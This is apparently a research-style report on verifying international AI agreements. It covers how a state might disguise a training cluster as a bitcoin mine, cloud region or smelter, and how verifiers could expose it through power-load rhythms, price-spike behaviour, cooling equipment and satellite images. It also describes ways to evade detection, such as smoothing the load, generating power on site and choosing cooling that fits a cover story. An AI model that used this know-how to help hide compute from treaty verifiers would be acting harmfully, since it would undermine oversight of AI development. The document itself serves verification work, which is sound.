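# Disguising AI training sites as bitcoin mines, cloud regions or industrial plants: what would give them away

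## What a training cluster needs and who could notice it

A disguised AI training site is a large computing facility that a state passes off as something else, such as a bitcoin mine or a metal smelter, to train AI models in breach of an international agreement. No agreement limiting AI training is in force, but researchers have drafted several, most of which depend on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The state doing the checking, called the verifier, has to decide whether another state's claimed use for a site fits the traces the site leaves.

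### The parts of a cluster

A frontier training cluster links thousands of AI chips or more over a fast network to train one of the most capable models of its time. The chips sit in servers stacked in racks. Huawei, the biggest AI chip developer in China, builds a system that joins 384 of its Ascend chips to work as one large machine. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, 16,000 chips would need about 42 of these systems and draw 23 megawatts (MW).

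The network between the chips, or interconnect, matters because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. Each chip computes its share, and the chips exchange results before the next step begins. Operators therefore want the chips close together, which is why frontier training has mostly taken place in very large buildings.

Much of the rest of the site powers and cools the chips. Electricity comes from the grid or from generators on or near the site and passes through transformers, often with batteries alongside. Nearly all of it becomes heat, which chillers, cooling towers or banks of large fans have to move into the air.

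Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers that it takes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A cluster's capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, and one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets this at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP.

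IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses. An H100 with its share of the server needs about 1 kW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses a slightly higher figure, about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. The computing capacity a site gets from a given amount of power depends on its chips, because newer chips do more work per watt and Chinese chips do less than American ones.

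### How large the sites are

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that works from satellite images, permits and company filings, gives the site 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, 946 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $35.8 billion in its profile *Colossus 2*. Builders began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by that October and 946 MW by June 2026. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers by September 2025 and tracked the gas turbines that SpaceXAI had installed just across the state border in Mississippi.

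Colossus 2 has the largest computing capacity in the world, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, ahead of it in power, at 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By its count, cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the power the computers use, so Colossus 2 as a whole would need 1.1 to 1.4 gigawatts at full capacity, although sites of this kind typically run at 60 to 80% of capacity. Epoch AI also finds that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents.

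The Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from the visible cooling equipment that four of its buildings could support up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that only 170 MW was in operation in November 2026. One of the four buildings had not yet started up, and the estimate assumes that only about 76% of the racks were filled. The site's chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but uses 18% as much power. A verifier who knew a site's power but not its chips could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two or more.

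Either site may contain several clusters or serve several purposes. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and the operator of any large data center can divide it among many customers and jobs.

### What a state would have to declare

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and their draft is among the strictest proposals. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a set size (10^24 FLOP in the draft), monitors smaller ones down to a lower limit, and allows large groups of AI chips only in monitored facilities. The parties would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Other proposals would keep large training runs legal but attach duties to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,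 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers, before they release a new model widely, to test whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Under either kind of rule, a state would have to report its large clusters and say what they do. A declared site is one that a state has reported with a stated use that others can check.

The larger a training cluster is, the harder it is for a state to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which software searched satellite images for data centers. It found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide those facilities, so the test tells us little about whether the software would find a site that a state was determined to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.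 Still, a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs heavy power equipment, a construction crew and a great deal of cooling, and the state would have to keep all of them unnoticed for years.

Giving a visible site an innocent explanation is easier than hiding it. Many legitimate operations use as much electricity as a training cluster. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and individual sites reach 500 MW. Plants that run continuous industrial processes also draw large, steady loads. Wasil and colleagues list disguising data centers as other high-energy facilities among the main weaknesses of remote verification methods. A false explanation also has a political advantage. Discovering an unreported cluster is itself evidence of a breach, but if the other state reported the site years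 ago as a bitcoin mine, the verifier first has to show that it is not one.

Lying about what a site is for has a drawback for the state, because it gives the verifier a claim to check, which an undescribed site does not. A site with a claimed use ought to produce particular things, such as coins for a bitcoin mine, metal for a smelter or customers for a cloud service, and their absence counts against the claim.

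Verification can therefore fail because nobody finds the site, or because people find it and believe the false explanation. Baker and colleagues similarly separate accounting for the use of known data centers from ruling out hidden ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in more detail where chips might be. They could be at sites the state never declared to be data centers, or inside declared data centers, whether in plain sight among other servers, in secret rooms, or in rooms that supposedly hold no chips. A training cluster inside a supposed smelter is an undeclared data center at a known address, while a forbidden training run inside a cloud region takes place at a declared data center, where only the account of the work is false.

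A smaller cluster might well go unfound. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its public database covered 46% (range 30–79%) of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026. Most of the rest is not secret. Many of the missing sites are too small for the database or are in countries it covers thinly, and intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites than it lists. Somebody will almost certainly have seen the building that houses a frontier-size cluster, so detection is more likely to fail because people believe a false explanation for it.

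### Who could notice

Satellites can observe a site without permission from the state below. Ordinary images show buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and the order of construction, and thermal images show which parts are warm. In January 2026 the company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that heat is visible across the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. Satellites and signals intelligence make up most of what arms-control treaties call national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another state without its cooperation. Satellites show the outline of an activity but not which computation a chip is running.

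Utilities and grid operators know how much electricity a site takes and how the load changes from minute to minute. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use the total to estimate how many FLOP a known data center has performed, though only accurately enough to catch large violations. To get this data, the verifier needs the utility's cooperation, its own meters on the grid, or spies. A site can also bypass the utility by running its own generators, though turbines are visible and need fuel deliveries.

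Chip makers and customs offices can follow the hardware before it reaches any building. Few companies supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Customs records would show a surge of imports beyond what a country's declared sites need. Banks see the payments. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a LessWrong post that borrows its approach from anti-money-laundering work, lists other warning signs, including shell companies, orders split between several firms, and job advertisements for data center staff.

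Blockchain records can help test only the claim that a site is a bitcoin mine. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so if the owner names its accounts or mining pool, anyone can compare the coins the owner receives with what a mine of the claimed size should earn.

Insiders include employees, contractors and people who live near the site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, and less dependent on new technology than monitoring devices on chips. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A state can also stop its employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

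Inspectors get closest to the hardware, and can count chips, read serial numbers and compare activity logs with the declared use. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for challenge inspections, which one party demands at short notice because of a suspicion. But that suspicion has to be strong enough to justify the inspection, and it has to come from someone other than the inspectors.

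A cheating state can give orders to some of these observers, namely its own utility, customs office and workforce. It does not control foreign satellites, the Bitcoin ledger or foreign chip makers. However, a state that makes its own chips, as China does, escapes much of the check that foreign chip makers provide.

### The cover stories and the test

A bitcoin mine would explain a large, steady demand for electricity and long halls full of computing machines. A smelter, an electrolysis plant or a steelworks would explain a similar demand without any computers. An ordinary cloud region, a group of data centers that rents out computing, would let the state admit to having AI chips and lie only about their use. An underground or underwater site would hide the building, but the state would still have to explain the excavation, the power supply and the waste heat.

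Others may notice the construction of an underground or underwater site and still not know what it is for. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods of looking for underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other projects. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) covers thermal, acoustic and visual detection, and whether anyone could build them at the necessary scale.

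Whether a training site is disguised as a bitcoin mine, a cloud region or an industrial plant, the cover story must match every type of evidence at once, at the claimed scale, for the months that training takes. A building can look like a mine from above but have a very different electricity load, and a state that makes the load match still has to account for the chips. A few real mining machines near the gate do not explain 300 MW, so the verifier should compare the amount of mining with the power used, rather than check only whether any mining takes place. A site that looks like a mine in one satellite image also has to look like one the following week.

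The condition about time is the weakest of the three. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, which fits a state that trains near the frontier on an ordinary-sized cluster. But a site with the capacity of Colossus 2, running at half its peak speed, could in theory perform 10^25 FLOP, the compute of a 2024 frontier training run, in about five hours. Monitoring the load for months would do little to help a verifier detect a violation that short.

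## Electricity load: how training differs from mining, cloud services and heavy industry

A five-hour training run would barely change a site's monthly electricity bill. A meter that takes several readings a second could still detect it, because training makes thousands of chips raise and lower their power together, often about once a second. A verifier with only hourly or monthly figures must look for slower patterns, such as whether the site shuts down when electricity becomes expensive.

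### Why a training cluster's power swings

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many times. In each iteration, every chip uses its share of a small batch of data to calculate how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change, then waits until all the chips have combined their results. A chip uses close to its maximum power while it computes and much less while it waits. Because all the chips compute and wait at the same time, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each iteration.

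Checkpoints and failures cause longer dips. The operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and the chips do little during the save. If one chip breaks, the others have to wait, and the load can stay low until the operator restarts the run from the last checkpoint.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, gives power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. The interval between dips ranges from a second or less to a few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job, and the swings are strongest between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). Swings can reach tens of megawatts in a single data center. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has warned that a large data center's demand may fall by 300 megawatts in moments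 as one phase of training ends, then climb back just as suddenly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates how big the swing could be. An H100 draws up to 700 W when computing and about 100 W when idle. Power supplies lose about a tenth of what they take in, so the difference at the grid is 600 W ÷ 0.9, or 667 W per chip. If 100,000 chips switched together, the site's load would swing by 66.7 MW. Real chips do not always drop to idle power. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a drop of about 30% in their model of a training load. They based the model on published research because operators keep measurements of whole facilities private. Depending on which assumption is used, a 100 MW site with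 about 75,000 H100s would swing by roughly 20 to 50 MW.

Hourly averages hide all of this. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training at that resolution as a large, fairly steady industrial load, with chips often close to 80% busy for days or months.

### The loads a state might claim

The machines in a bitcoin mine guess numbers without waiting for one another, so the small fluctuations in their power draw mostly cancel. Random variation across N independent machines grows only with the square root of N, while synchronised variation grows with N. If a 100 MW mine had 28,000 machines of 3.5 kW each, and each machine's draw varied randomly by about 175 W, the total would vary by about 29 kW (175 W × √28,000). That is 0.03% of the load and roughly a thousandth of the swing in a training cluster of the same size.

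Mining machines can also stop at almost any time, and the owner loses only the coins the machines would have earned. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) ranks crypto mining as the most flexible kind of computing load and AI training as much less flexible than conventional cloud computing, though its load profiles are synthetic. Miners readily take part in demand response, in which grid operators pay customers to cut their use when supply is short. Riot Platforms, which mines in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power and demand-response credits for August 2023, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month.

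An ordinary cloud region's load follows customer demand, so it tends to rise during the day and fall at night and at weekends. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes the same daily and weekly pattern for inference (running finished models for users). The cycle is weaker if a region serves several time zones or fills quiet hours with jobs that can wait.

An aluminium smelter passes a constant current through a long line of cells that hold molten metal, and its load is nearly flat day and night. It can reduce power for an hour or two. After roughly four or five hours without power, the contents of the cells begin to solidify, and a restart can take months.

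An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel in batches of about an hour, has the most erratic load of the group. The scrap shifts as it melts and keeps breaking or short-circuiting the arc, so the power can jump by tens of megawatts within a second, at irregular intervals. Between batches the furnace draws almost no power.

| | AI training | Bitcoin mine | General cloud region | Aluminium smelter | Arc furnace |
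|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor (average draw ÷ peak draw) | High while a run lasts | Close to 100%, less any hours switched off | Moderate to high | Very high | Moderate, with gaps between batches |
| Swings within seconds | Large and regular, unless smoothed | Almost none | Small and irregular | Very small | Large and irregular |
| Daily cycle | None | None, apart from shutdowns in expensive hours | Clear, lower at weekends | None | Follows batches and shifts |
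| Response to price | Little, because idle chips cost more than power | Stops when power costs more than the coins earn | Can move some jobs to other hours or sites | Modest cuts for an hour or two | Can move batches to cheaper hours |
| Response to grid emergencies | Can pause after a checkpoint, at a cost in time | Stops within minutes, often for payment | Tends to switch to backup power | Brief cuts only | Can delay the next batch |

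In hourly data, training looks most like a smelter, or like a mine that never switches off. Data taken several times a second would distinguish it from both unless the operator smooths the load. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that the way AI training's power draw changes makes it unlike any earlier industrial facility. That claim holds up well against a smelter but less well against an arc furnace, which grid engineers have long had to accommodate. An arc furnace is the only load in the table that would explain swings of tens of megawatts within seconds, but a training cluster's swings would be far too regular for a furnace, and the cluster would not stop every hour as a furnace does.

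### One month at a supposed 100 MW mine

Suppose a state has declared a 100 MW bitcoin mine on a grid with market prices, and the utility gives the verifier a month of load readings taken every 15 minutes. If the site is really a training cluster, it might hold 75,000 H100s. Assume mining earns $80 per megawatt-hour of electricity and an H100-hour is worth $2.

On ordinary days, power readings would do little to distinguish a training site from a bitcoin mine, because both draw a steady load. A 100 MW site could use at most 74,400 megawatt-hours in a 31-day month, a total the verifier could compare with the coins the site earned. A sudden 60 MW drop at 3 a.m. that lasted 40 minutes might be a failed training run or a tripped transformer. Several such drops each week, with no equipment failure to explain them, would be harder to reconcile with a mine, where thousands of machines run independently.

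During a heat wave, the grid operator may ask large customers to cut their use in the afternoon. A bitcoin mine enrolled in demand response should drop to a few megawatts within minutes and resume in the evening. A company running a training cluster would be reluctant to stop it, and the cluster's load might rise in the afternoon because chillers work harder in hot weather. Many mines cool their machines with fans alone, so heat would change their load less. The verifier would need to know whether the site had enrolled, since the operator of a mine outside the scheme has no duty to respond.

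The price spike is more revealing. If the price rose to $500 per megawatt-hour for six hours, running the mine would cost $300,000 for 600 megawatt-hours and earn $48,000 in bitcoin, so its owner ought to switch it off. Running the training cluster would cost the same $300,000 but provide chip time worth $900,000 (75,000 × $2 × 6), so its owner would have good reason to keep it on. At these values, the two would behave differently at any price between $80 and $1,500 per megawatt-hour. Above $1,500, the cluster's owner would also save money by stopping.

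A site that keeps running through the price spike is therefore not behaving like a profitable mine. The one innocent explanation is that the miner has a fixed-price contract and no right to resell its power, so it gains nothing by stopping. The verifier should therefore see the contract as well as the meter readings. Switching off is much weaker evidence that a site is a mine, because a state that expected the test could pause training for those six hours and lose only 0.8% of the month. The test also requires a price spike, which a government that sets electricity prices itself can avoid.

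A site's response to grid faults is a poor way to tell training from mining or cloud services, because large computing sites of all kinds often drop off the grid when a fault disturbs the voltage. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a line fault on July 22, 2026, after which data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and took roughly 3,000 MW off the grid. In Texas, most of the large loads that have dropped out after faults since 2023 were crypto sites, according to presentations at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). A training cluster could react much as a mine does, because AI data centers commonly leave their computers without backup batteries and restart from a checkpoint after an interruption, according to a NERC white paper attached to Eubanks (2025), *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*.

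### Finding the rhythm of training

With more frequent readings, the verifier can look for the rhythm of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run in the power draw of an entire facility. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency loses track of it.

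Their method borrows a technique from passive sonar. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and compares each result with the median for that frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to trace the strongest path through the recording, with a penalty for every jump:

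score = (sum of the log strengths along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36

A training run produces a strong frequency line that drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with few jumps and score well. Inference load varies over a broad range of frequencies. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for declaring that a site is training.

In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that replaced a declared inference workload, and all of them when the rhythm drifted moderately. The best fixed-frequency test caught 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

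Kimpson and colleagues allowed a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute recordings, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no AI training. They therefore built a second test that combines evidence from many recordings and keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% per run. They also simulated eight ways an operator might disturb the rhythm. Only one often hid training, and in its strongest form it hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. The second test still detected 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In an experiment on a small model, this disguise meant that training needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, although the increase might differ for a frontier model.

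All the power data came from a model, and the part that describes inference has not been checked against real measurements. The detector also responds to any regular load of the right frequency, so a group of servers that only processes incoming prompts might trigger it, as might an ordinary program with a similar cycle.

The study did not include mines, smelters or furnaces. Training should be easier to detect against the steady background load of a mine or smelter than against inference. An arc furnace would be harder, because irregular jumps in its load could hide the rhythm of training. The method would be most useful at a supposed mine, where no permitted training could explain the rhythm. At a cloud region that may legally do some training, finding a rhythm would not establish which job caused it or how large the job was.

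Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on the power supply of a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues report that the probe took ten million readings a second and that analysis of its readings distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, though some attempts at disguise defeated it. Such a probe requires access to the servers, and a verifier with that access could look at whether they are mining machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying chip activity from power consumption would probably be difficult when the adversary is a state. They suggested that temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible, because the verifier could then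 record examples of known workloads.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden computation a site could run, given its total energy use. That limit is about 20 times higher when the verifier has only power readings and a check on the declared number format than when the verifier can also rely on all the study's other checks and assumptions.

### Smoothing

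Operators have reasons other than disguise to remove the swings. Regular swings can resonate with generators and long transmission lines and damage equipment. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued its most serious level of alert over computing loads in May 2026, after events in which more than 1,000 MW of load disappeared from the grid within seconds.

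Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth these power swings. Software can give the chips meaningless calculations to do while they wait. Firmware in Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold power above a minimum. Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the dips and discharge when the chips compute. The firmware only partly smooths the load, because the minimum is at most 90% of a chip's rated power while short peaks can reach 110%. It also wastes energy, about 10.5% in one simulation. Batteries and capacitors waste less but cost more to install.

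Some of these methods already work at scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 GB200 chips, where software smoothing removed the training pulses from the site's power trace and reduced performance by less than 3%. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

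A power trace that looks flat on a chart may still contain a faint rhythm from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raised the chips' power during the waiting phase, and their detector still found every simulated training run. They have not tested it on measurements from a real site that smooths its load, and they acknowledge that a large enough energy store would erase the signal at the main meter. A second meter on the store would recover the signal, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier's meter has to go inside the building.

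A strong rhythm in a site's electricity load is good evidence of training, but a flat load is poor evidence of mining because software can smooth out training's swings. This smoothing also raises the average load, which makes the site look even more like a mine. The operator of a supposed mine would at least need to explain any large fast-acting batteries, since mining machines have no swings to smooth.

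### Who has the readings

The comparisons need load readings at different intervals. Hourly data over two or three weeks would show the daily and weekly cycle of a cloud region. It would also show whether a supposed smelter had lost power for six hours and returned to full load the next morning, which a real one could hardly do. Readings every 15 minutes are enough to show how a site responds to a price spike, while readings about a minute apart best show the batches of an arc furnace. Only detecting the rhythm of training requires more than one reading per second.

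Utilities already hold the slower data, but faster records are less common. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia, told NERC's conference that it had power-quality meters at the connection points of 51 data centers. Its engineers had found that they could not tell how an individual site behaved without such meters, even with fast instruments across the rest of the transmission network. Evergy, a utility in Missouri and Kansas, now requires high-speed monitoring at large customers' sites, according to Eubanks. A data center operator's own records may be too slow. In the 150 MW data center, the power supplies averaged their readings over a second, and the operator logged them every few seconds.

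Since a cheating state can give orders to its own utility, an agreement could require a tamper-evident meter, owned by the verifier, at every site above a certain size, including supposed mines and smelters. This would be much less intrusive than an inspection because the meter could sit on the incoming cable. Without a meter, the verifier might look for the rhythm of training in measurements taken elsewhere on the same grid. Ko and Zhu note that grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. A cluster of modest size or with a smoothed load would be much harder to detect this way, and detecting an oscillation does not reveal which site is causing it.

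A utility has no meter readings for a site that generates all its own power, and its records reveal little about the true load of a site that uses the grid only as a backup. A pipeline operator would notice the roughly 20 million cubic feet of gas that a 100 MW gas plant burns each day, but daily delivery totals don't show how the load changes from second to second. The site's operator also has a stronger reason to smooth the load when running on its own turbines, because there is no large grid to absorb the swings. The verifier may have to estimate the site's power from the heat it gives off.

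## Buildings, cooling equipment and heat seen from outside

A computing site gives off almost exactly as much energy in heat as it takes in as electricity, because the light leaving through optical fibres carries away a negligible amount and the chips store none from one day to the next. Batteries can delay the heat by a few hours, but a site that draws 100 MW on average still has to give off about 100 MW of heat on average. A state disguising a training cluster can therefore choose how the heat leaves the site but can't reduce the amount without using less electricity.

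A bitcoin mine gives off as much heat as an AI training site of the same size, so heat is a better guide to how much power a site uses than to what the power is for. Heat can also reveal power that grid meters miss. A supposed mine that buys 30 MW from the grid and gives off 100 MW of heat must have another source of power. If that source is a gas plant on the site, the plant adds heat of its own. A plant generating 100 MW burns gas at a rate of about 250 MW, and most of the other 150 MW leaves through the exhaust stacks. The operator could pipe some of the heat to a town or to greenhouses, but would need customers for it in summer too.

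### How the heat leaves

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes only about 1.2 kilojoules, so an air-cooled site has to move a lot of air. To remove 100 MW in air that warms by 15 °C, fans have to move about 5,600 cubic metres every second (100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 15)). Evaporative cooling needs a far smaller volume of water, because each kilogram absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates. Removing 100 MW this way would take about 42 kilograms a second, or 3,600 tonnes a day. River water warmed by 15 °C could remove the same heat at a flow of 1.6 cubic metres a second.

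| Method | How it works | What a satellite can see | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air | Fans blow air straight through the building | Walls or roof vents full of fans, little else | Most bitcoin mines, some cloud halls |
| Dry coolers | Liquid carries heat to outdoor radiators with fans | Rows of flat units with many small fans | Liquid-cooled mines, liquid-cooled AI halls |
| Chillers | Refrigeration makes water colder than the outside air | Boxes with small fans, or nothing if the chillers are indoors | Cloud regions, many AI halls |
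| Cooling towers | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | A few very large fans, sometimes a plume of vapour | Large cloud and AI sites with enough water |
| Discharge to water | Pumps return warmed water to a river, lake or sea | Intakes, outfalls and a warm patch of water | Power stations, rarely data centers |

Mining machines tolerate hot air, so most mines need only fans. Chillers would add to the electricity bill, and a mine's profit depends on cheap electricity. Ordinary cloud servers need cooler air, which their operators usually provide with chillers or by evaporating water.

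The newest AI servers are cooled more like mining machines than earlier ones were. Cold plates on the chips pass most of the heat to water, which can be as warm as about 45 °C in Nvidia's recent systems. In a cool climate, dry coolers can handle water that warm without refrigeration. Some mine owners also immerse their machines in liquid and use dry coolers outside, so a liquid-cooled mine and a liquid-cooled AI hall could have much the same equipment visible from above.

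The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, built by the Chinese energy company Envision, is an AI site of this newer kind. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a single water loop that serves both liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers without a central chiller plant. A verifier who relied on chillers to identify AI sites would miss this campus.

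The type of cooling can still contradict a cover story. If the owner of a supposed mine says that fans cool the machines with outside air, rows of dry coolers need an explanation. So do new coolers beside a mine whose buildings have not grown, because the owner may have replaced the mining machines with something else.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI estimates the power of most data centers from their cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told 404 Media that his team often has little direct information about a site's power, but that once it has an estimate, it can work out computing capacity and construction cost (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

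An analyst starts by identifying the type of cooling unit in a high-resolution image, then counts the units and the fans on each. The diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit also go into the model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For an air-cooled chiller, the number of fans alone gives a good estimate of how much heat the unit can remove. Cooling towers need a separate formula. The rest is arithmetic:

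IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

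For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the cooling capacity estimated from its cooling towers closely matches the figure implied by a permit. The building has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute for the site, which is about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

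Epoch AI warns that actual capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, because the same cooling unit removes different amounts of heat at different settings. The errors have been smaller at sites where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimate with another, such as one based on the number of chips. There the model gave 77% to 118% of the other figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the comparison somewhat understates its errors. Those sites also belonged to companies with no reason to mislead anyone about their cooling. For a site that a state is disguising, a factor of two is the safer assumption, so an estimate of 100 MW would mean anything from 50 to 200 MW.

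Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a large error in a power estimate. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centers are easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space.

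Even a correct fan count measures installed cooling, not the heat the site gives off today. Owners size cooling for the hottest day of the year, add spare units, and may install it before the servers arrive. The count therefore gives a rough ceiling on the site's power, provided that all the cooling is visible.

Other equipment can narrow the range. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from company statements and some from its own models. For Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI compared the 286 MW implied by the cooling equipment with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The highest figure is about a third above the lowest. A state could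 forge a permit, but it could not easily fake cooling equipment, a substation and generators of matching size and still run the site.

Backup generators also help distinguish mines, cloud regions and training sites. Cloud customers expect their services to survive a power cut, so cloud regions have long rows of diesel generators. A mine can stop at almost any time and has little use for them. Training falls between the two, and Epoch AI notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load. A site with rows of generators is therefore unlikely to be a mine, but a site without them could be a mine or a training cluster.

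### Identical buildings at Horinger

The Horinger campus has three zones, each containing nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the whole North zone from their estimate of the site's AI capacity because of the cooling equipment visible on its roofs. One North building had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling equipment. Buildings in the South zone had many more cooling towers and chillers. Neither zone's equipment had changed for at least six months.

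Cottier and Bye say that modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so a hall full of them needs far more cooling than an ordinary cloud hall of the same size. This difference would help inspectors check a state's claim that a training site was a cloud region with conventional servers. It would not help with a supposed bitcoin mine, because mining machines also pack a lot of power into a small space.

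Satellite images can also show whether a building is running. Many satellites record the colours of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour and leaves coloured ghost images. Cottier and Bye found these over several cooling towers at Horinger, and what looked like condensed vapour in another image. One of the four buildings with dense cooling showed neither. In Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, a December 2025 image of Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, in northern China, seems to show snow in the fan openings of some chillers but not others. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so the chillers with snow were probably off.

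Moving fans and vapour from cooling towers show that some equipment is running, but equipment may also be running without these signs. A moving fan doesn't indicate the load, and a tower without vapour may be in dry air. Thermal images are a more direct way to look for the heat.

### Older evidence from uranium plants

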